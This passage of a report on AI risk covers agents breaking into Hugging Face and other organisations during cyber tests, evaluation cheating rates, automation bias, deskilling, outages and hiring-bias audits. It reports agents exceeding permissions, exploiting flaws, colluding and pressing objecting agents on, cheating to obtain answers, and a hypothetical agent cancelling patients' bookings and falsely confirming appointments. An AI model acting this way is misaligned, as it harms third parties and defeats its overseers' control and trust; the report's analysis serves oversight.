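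Suppose a manager asks an agent to book appointments for 40 patients when no slots are free. A weak agent tries for a while and then reports failure or, worse, confirms 40 appointments that don't exist, and the patients turn up for nothing. A strong agent notices that the booking program doesn't check whose patient number is in the page address, so it can open other patients' pages. It cancels 40 of their appointments and books the freed slots, reading several hundred private records in the process. It then truthfully tells the manager that all 40 patients have appointments.

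Both agents had the same bad instruction, and both took a forbidden route when the permitted one was closed. The strong agent did more damage because it could find a software flaw, a skill that the program's maker would have found useful. An agent's skills and permissions limit the damage it can do, but a skilled agent can sometimes get around its permissions, as the strong agent did with the login rules that stopped the weak one. Greater skill therefore raises the severity of a failure in the formula for expected harm, even if both agents fail equally often.

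A more capable agent might also avoid the failure, by finding two unused hours in a visiting doctor's diary or working out that the manager would not want anyone's appointment cancelled.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws, many of which do not allow a full takeover. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

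OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, though no person had told them to.

OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none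 of this touched its own customers' data. It paused some training afterwards, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

METR concluded that the intruding agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, though Hugging Face thought they were after the test answers. Most of them had already cheated to get the secret text that counts as a solution, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents attacked another company for days without gaining any points. This suggests that the value of a task is a poor predictor of the harm an agent may do in pursuing it.

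Some agents carried on after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Others refused to take part. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, played a smaller role. OpenAI describes the research model as highly persistent, so persistence probably mattered as well as skill.

METR's account is independent but limited. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Because there were so many, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They studied how the agents in the incident behaved and did not check OpenAI's own report on it,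 so the description of the damage depends on the two companies involved.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It had run the evaluation without many of the protections that its public products have. When it later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. The break-in is strong evidence of what capable agents can do with few safeguards, but we can infer little from it about how often a customer's agent would try something similar.

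### Other systems that agents reached

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had reached the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left internet access on, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without it. The models treated the real computers as part of the exercise.

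According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one model got into a live production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Two of the affected organisations did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information.

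These models used weak passwords and services that required no login. A much less skilled agent could have done the same, so the open connection explains these cases better than the models' skill does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used exposed credentials, but they combined them with previously unreported vulnerabilities, so advanced skill contributed much more to that attack.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. One evaluation can produce many transcripts, so these two numbers do not give a failure rate.

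Government testers at AISI have had similar trouble. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that had no solution because staff had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

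OpenAI has since looked further back through its records and has notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases its agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials. In others they had posted material on outside websites that then needed cleaning up. OpenAI also found 53 instances in which agents had uploaded users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it still ranks the July break-in as the most severe case.

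Before these incidents, a typical example of a harmful agent failure was an agent sending a private image to an outside tool. The takeover of another company's servers is worse, which supports the premise that the worst failures become more severe as agents become more capable. But part of the apparent increase may come from better records, since companies searched hundreds of millions of transcripts only after July.

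### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

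The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. It states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, the public disclosures left out about two thirds of the incidents.

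California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

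The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then notified Hugging Face.

California still has to prove its case, but OpenAI has conceded part of the argument that the attack was foreseeable. It says that an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Sabin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs. If the attack was foreseeable, its severity was due to OpenAI's choices about testing as well as its models' skill.

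### How often agents break the rules

AISI has measured how often models cheat in its cyber tests by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs, but how often they tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that developers' training methods strongly shape this behaviour, so frequent cheating may be avoidable in capable models. Its counts are lower limits, because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some attempts. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them would not reliably reveal the missed attempts.

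A cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, regardless of how much harm results. A run in which an agent copies an answer from a website counts the same as one in which it attacks a company. Suppose one model cheats in 40% of runs and another in 1%, but the second model's cheating does 100 times as much harm on average. The second model would then do more harm per run.

AISI's results give no reason to expect models to misbehave less often just because they are more capable, so replacing old models with newer ones may not by itself shrink the problem. Developers would have to keep training against the misbehaviour, as OpenAI is doing by rewarding models that stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. AISI cautions that removing the behaviour may not be easy, since researchers reported it in leading models more than a year ago.

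Suppose developers reduce rule-breaking to 1% of each agent's tasks. A company that runs 1,000 agent tasks a day should still expect about ten violations daily. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect. A rate measured on agents working alone could also be far too low for a group, because agents can influence one another. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents built on what a few had discovered, and some dropped their objections after another agent urged them on.

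Public models' rates are also weak evidence about models still in development, such as the one that led the July attack. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a public model may behave worse in real use than it did in the test.

### Five factors for judging an action

An organisation can limit the damage an agent does without knowing how often it fails. The table rephrases the NCSC's five factors for automated actions as questions and applies them to an agent that is allowed to move any of a clinic's appointments overnight without approval.

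| Factor | Question | Answer for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people or systems can the action affect? | Every patient with a booking |
| Impact | How badly could a mistake hurt one of them? | Usually a wasted trip, occasionally a late diagnosis |
| Criticality | How much depends on the system? | The clinic can't run its day without the diary |
| Predictability | Can staff foresee what the agent will do? | Fairly well if there are free slots, poorly if there are none |
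| Reversibility | Can staff undo it? | Easily, until patients have read their messages |

The clinic can easily improve some of these answers. Limiting the agent to ten moves a night reduces its reach. If the agent holds all messages until eight in the morning, a receptionist can check the changes first and restore the old diary if necessary. Excluding urgent referrals reduces the impact. The diary remains just as critical, so the clinic has reason to keep a copy that the agent cannot change.

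These answers cover only the action the clinic had in mind. The strong agent also read several hundred private records, which no one can undo. The clinic should therefore ask the same five questions about the worst thing the agent could do with its access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners warn against giving agents overly broad access and note that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

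Narrow permissions would not have been enough here, because the agent needed only a patient's login and the missing check. A limit on how many records one account may open in an hour would have slowed the agent, as it would slow someone trying to steal records.

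## What happens when people and institutions rely on a model

The receptionist's morning review of the agent's changes protects patients only if she reads each change. After six months without a mistake, she may approve the whole list at a glance, and the clinic may have stopped teaching new staff to run the diary by hand. These habits save time while the agent works well, but they make its next failure worse.

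### Use, trust, reliance and dependence

| Term | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model's output enters the work | Does anyone ask the model? |
| Trust | A belief that the output is probably right | How many errors does the person expect? |
| Reliance on the output | Acting on it without an independent check | Does the person check, and could the person notice an error? |
| Dependence | Having no working alternative | Could the work go on without the model? |

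A doctor can use a model without relying on its output, for example by asking it to draft a letter and then comparing every dose in the letter with the patient's record. Such a check works only if the person doing it could notice an error. A receptionist can spot a wrong surname, but if she doesn't know the usual dose of a medicine, rereading the letter won't help her spot a wrong dose.

People who distrust a model may still rely on it because they have no time to check its output. A clinic can also carefully check every letter the model drafts and still depend on it, if nobody has time to write 200 letters a day.

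### Why better automation can weaken its supervisors

The classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about factories and power stations that run under automatic control, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

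Even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. When Bainbridge wrote, many operators had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge reports concern that later generations would lack that experience. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely step in.

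*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies, and it concerns machines whose failures eventually show up on a dial. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a language model's errors can be harder to see, because a fluent letter with the wrong dose looks like any other letter.

The clinics' letters show how the problem could develop. Suppose a model writes 100,000 letters a year with errors in 2% of them, and staff spend a minute checking each letter and catch 90% of the errors. They find one about every 56 minutes. A new model makes errors in only 0.4% of letters, so staff checking just as carefully would find one about every four and a half hours. With fewer errors to find, staff start to skim and get less practice at recognising them, and eventually they catch only 30%.

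| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with an error | 2,000 (2%) | 400 (0.4%) |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 200 | 280 |
| Uncaught errors per letter | 2% × 0.1 = 0.2% | 0.4% × 0.7 = 0.28% |

The new model makes one-fifth as many errors as the old one, but 40% more errors reach patients because staff catch a smaller share of them. Staff would have to catch at least half of the new model's errors to keep the number reaching patients from rising.

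Staff missed a tenth of the old model's errors, so careless checking of the new model's letters can increase the share of errors they miss by a factor of ten at most, when they miss every one. If the failure rate fell more than tenfold, fewer errors would reach patients even if nobody checked the letters.

### Experiments on wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little scrutiny. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1990s, and recent experiments have tested it with language models.

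Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and give a confident wrong answer to others. People consulted it on about half the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

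Participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those who had it scored 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, whether or not they consulted it. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it.

In a later experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether each one was right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

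*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at feedback without payment. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer.

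When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record persuaded them on the last question 95% of the time, and the model with the bad record did so 61% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 90% and 89%.

Students had been unsure of those last answers, so they had little reason to defend them. A further experiment ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with about 95% confidence. Without feedback, the always-wrong model still persuaded 48% of students to abandon their correct answer, compared with only 21% with feedback.

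The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, which the developer of an ordinary assistant would not do. The results are therefore better evidence of what persuasive errors can do than of how often people encounter them. They do suggest that a clinic should find out which mistakes its staff get feedback on. Staff will hear about a wrong appointment time when the patient arrives, but they may never hear about a wrong dose, because the patient may not learn that the letter caused it.

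Surveys of trust may not detect this kind of reliance. In the group without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one, yet followed both equally often. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, people who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers.

Access to a model can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing details that their model almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%.

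Access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% among participants with no money at stake. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised the average from 30 to 76 out of 100. People followed the model less when they received small payments for right answers and equal fines for wrong ones, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without access.

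This matters in a clinic because staff who know they don't have an answer often ask the right person. A receptionist unsure about a dose would ask the doctor, but may not after reading a confident answer. The questions were designed to make the model fail, so the experiments show how people treat wrong answers but don't measure how common those answers are.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even trained professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation in which such advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without it. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that adding an explanation does not reliably help.

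A randomised trial in real medical practice was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that doctors with and without a chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost impossible to tell apart. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But if its assessments were usually close to the doctors' own, copying would have changed the notes very little. The comparison also does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

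### Whether skill fades

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

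The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

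The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, and other things changed when the centres began using the tool. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

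The study's own figures give further reasons for caution. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both later figures. The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could mean that their earlier rates were unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so it is unclear how much the decline harmed patients.

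van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may practise detection less when a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

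A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
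|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the only clear change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

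These studies give only weak support to the idea that experts lose a skill within months. They also concern a specialised detection tool, and general-purpose models could affect a much wider range of skills. Researchers have done less to test Bainbridge's concern about people who never learn to work unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but it included only six doctors.

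### When the service stops

Organisations that depend on a model can be harmed if it becomes unavailable, even if it never makes a mistake. A clear example of harm from a shared dependency comes from security software rather than general-purpose AI. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

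Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. It was so disruptive because many of these machines belonged to organisations that provide important services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers' staff had to repair many of the machines one by one, which took days.

AI services have had outages too. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed for many users for much of the day, and other companies' products lost the functions that ran on OpenAI's models. On 20 October, a fault in Amazon's cloud service took down the AI search service Perplexity and many other apps. On 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A clinic that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both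 that day, even though neither model had failed.

Smaller failures can also interrupt work. In Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment, the model did not respond to about 10% of requests, possibly because it was overloaded. For the next experiment, the researchers showed participants answers they had collected from the model in advance.

A supplier can also withdraw a model permanently. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment, is no longer available. A clinic that had tested its letters on that model would have to test them again on a replacement.

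An organisation can find out whether it depends on a model by switching the model off for half a day and seeing what work stops. Doing this regularly also keeps staff's skills in use. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Bainbridge suggested that operators of automated plants run them by hand for a short time in each shift.

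### When reliance is justified

Relying on a more accurate source is often rational. Double-checking it wastes time and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of the doctors who had the model would probably have scored higher by copying its answers. But the facts of each case had already been gathered, and gathering them is much of a doctor's work with a real patient.

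The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment helped people on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. If its right and wrong answers were equally common, people with access got about 51% of the questions right, and people without it got 46%. If people treated its answers the same way at other levels of accuracy, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time to leave them no worse off. But these were trick questions that people often get wrong on their own. On the film questions, where the model was almost never right, access made people's answers much less accurate.

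A lower average error rate does not justify relying on a model if its errors fall on the most important cases. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a year, 100 of them urgent. Mishandling a routine message does one unit of harm, and mishandling an urgent one does 100. Staff mishandle 3% of each kind, and a model mishandles 1% of all messages.

| | Routine messages mishandled | Urgent messages mishandled | Harm |
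|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 297 | 3 | 597 |
| Model, errors spread evenly | 99 | 1 | 199 |
| Model, errors concentrated on urgent messages | 90 | 10 | 1,090 |

If the model is equally likely to err on urgent and routine messages, it cuts the harm by two thirds. But it does more harm than the staff once six of its 100 errors fall on urgent messages, and with ten it does nearly twice as much, although it still makes only a third as many errors as they do. If separate tests show that the model does badly on urgent messages, staff could, for example, read every message that mentions chest pain and leave the routine ones to the model.

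An institution that relies on a model also needs a fallback for when the model is down. Suppose nobody can sort the messages during an outage, and an unsorted message does as much harm as a mishandled one. When the model's errors are spread evenly, its advantage over the staff is two percentage points. That advantage disappears if the model is down 2% of the time, or five days in a working year of 250.

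If staff can take over, a one-day outage causes about 2 units of harm instead of 80. They might stay in practice by sorting the messages themselves for half a day each month. Because they make more mistakes than the model, this would add about 10 units of harm a year. The practice would prevent about as much harm as it adds if it kept the clinic running through one such outage every eight years.

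## Biased outputs in decisions about people

A model's mistakes can mainly affect particular people, as well as particular kinds of message. Suppose the model that sorts the clinic's messages usually puts a message about back pain signed Greg ahead of an identical one signed Jamal. This consistent difference in treatment between otherwise equal cases is called bias.

Unequal outcomes do not prove bias in this sense. If older patients write about chest pain more often, a model that treats every message alike will still mark more of their messages as urgent. The higher rate of wrong predictions for Black defendants in the Broward County experiment does not prove it either, because their records may have differed from White defendants' in other ways.

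American regulators use the four-fifths rule as a first check on employers' outcomes, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) explains. If an employer selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate, it has to show that its criteria relate to the job. An employer that interviews 50% of White applicants would have to justify interviewing fewer than 40% of Black applicants.

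Stereotyped text is a separate problem from biased decisions. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) distinguishes allocational harm, such as losing a loan, from representational harm, such as a model's habit of assuming that an unknown child is a girl. It also cites research finding that standard bias tests do not reliably predict bias in realistic use. Whether a model writes stereotyped stories may therefore not predict whether it sorts messages fairly.

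### Testing with identical applications

Researchers measure bias in decisions with paired tests. They copy an application and change only a detail that signals the applicant's group, such as the name or, for age, the graduation date. If one version does better on average over many pairs, differences in qualifications cannot be the reason.

Economists first used this method on human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi recount.

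Names are imperfect signals because they also suggest income, education and citizenship. Removing them doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) left names off résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Some models then favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

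In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models act as hiring managers. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings from American companies, they made four pairs of candidate profiles, or 24,024 pairs in total. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model was given one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

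Only pairs in which the two names got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total, so White applicants had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. The table compares three OpenAI models.

| Model | Release | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap |
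|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points in favour of White applicants |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | None detected |

GPT-5.4-mini still gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its average gap was close to zero because the differences cancelled out. Some of these differences may have had nothing to do with names, since models can answer the same request differently when asked again.

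Nine of the thirteen models released after 2023 favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results could be due to chance once we allow for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

The audit included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation. The two later OpenAI models in the table are small versions, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. Larger models that reason before answering might behave differently.

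How much a gap in percentage points matters also depends on how many applicants succeed. GPT-3.5-turbo's output was "yes" for 91% of profiles, so Black applicants' success rate was about 98% of White applicants', well within the four-fifths rule. The gap in the 2004 experiment was not much larger, at about 3.2 points, but employers called back so few applicants that the rate for Black names was only two thirds of the rate for White names.

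### Why audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

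Older models gave different results depending on the question. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues had it make interview decisions. But when it acted as a recruiter in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for male versions of the same résumés. Across the five models in that paper, the male advantage ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%.

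These résumés differed in more than the name. A male version might describe a "technical lead" and a female version a "people manager". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar split without such descriptions. Models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were generally more likely to hire women but offered them less pay, which an employer would miss if it checked only who got hired.

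The rest of the prompt can also affect bias. Karvonen and Marks told models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no bias in a simple test. But when the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal these gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender was changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A manager reading the explanations would have found ordinary reasons for each decision.

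Random variation in a model's outputs can look like bias. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had two OpenAI models score the same 572 CVs seven times and drew up five-person shortlists from the scores. On average, 30% of the places on GPT-6 Luna's shortlists and 18% on GPT-6.1 Sol's differed from the model's usual choice. The researchers found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on either model's scores, but variation this large could hide a small effect. The variation is also unfair in itself, because a rejected applicant might have made the shortlist on another run.

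In medicine, the choice of model can matter much more than who the patient is. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models on patients in pain. None of their 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction, but the share of responses that gave a White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the configuration. Their results are less conclusive for opioids than for pain ratings. In a first study of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 points between patients.

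Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented identical applications side by side under different names, the models identified this as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. Gao and colleagues showed one profile at a time, which presumably made their test harder to recognise.

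### Small gaps and large numbers

If a screening model lowers a group's success rate by half a percentage point, no single applicant would notice. But across 10 million applications from that group, about 50,000 that would otherwise have succeeded would fail (10,000,000 × 0.005). The number of people affected is probably smaller, because many people send several applications.

A rarely used model can do less total harm even if its gap is much larger. A gap of 5 points across 20,000 applications changes 1,000 outcomes. Each applicant still faces ten times the disadvantage, so the employers who use that model have good reason to replace it.

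Even a large audit can miss gaps that matter at this scale. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.21 percentage points in favour of White applicants to 0.48 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Over 10 million applications from Black candidates, this range could mean anything from 21,000 fewer interviews to 48,000 more.

One company's software can screen applicants for many employers. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Different models can also share a bias, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links shared bias to some groups of applicants being more likely than others to be rejected by every employer.

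### People who follow biased advice

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendations. According to a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested whether reviewers correct a model's racial bias.

The researchers recruited people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All the candidates had men's names.

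The first round had no AI advice. In later rounds, participants saw recommendations that the researchers wrote to be balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on the preferences of three real language models. Participants had to choose three candidates, so they had to pick more from one group than the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

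| AI advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted the severely biased advice only a little. Results for low-status jobs were similar. Participants who called the advice unimportant mostly ignored severe bias when it fitted a common stereotype, for example by favouring White candidates for high-status jobs. Severe bias that went against the stereotype changed their choices by 49% on average.

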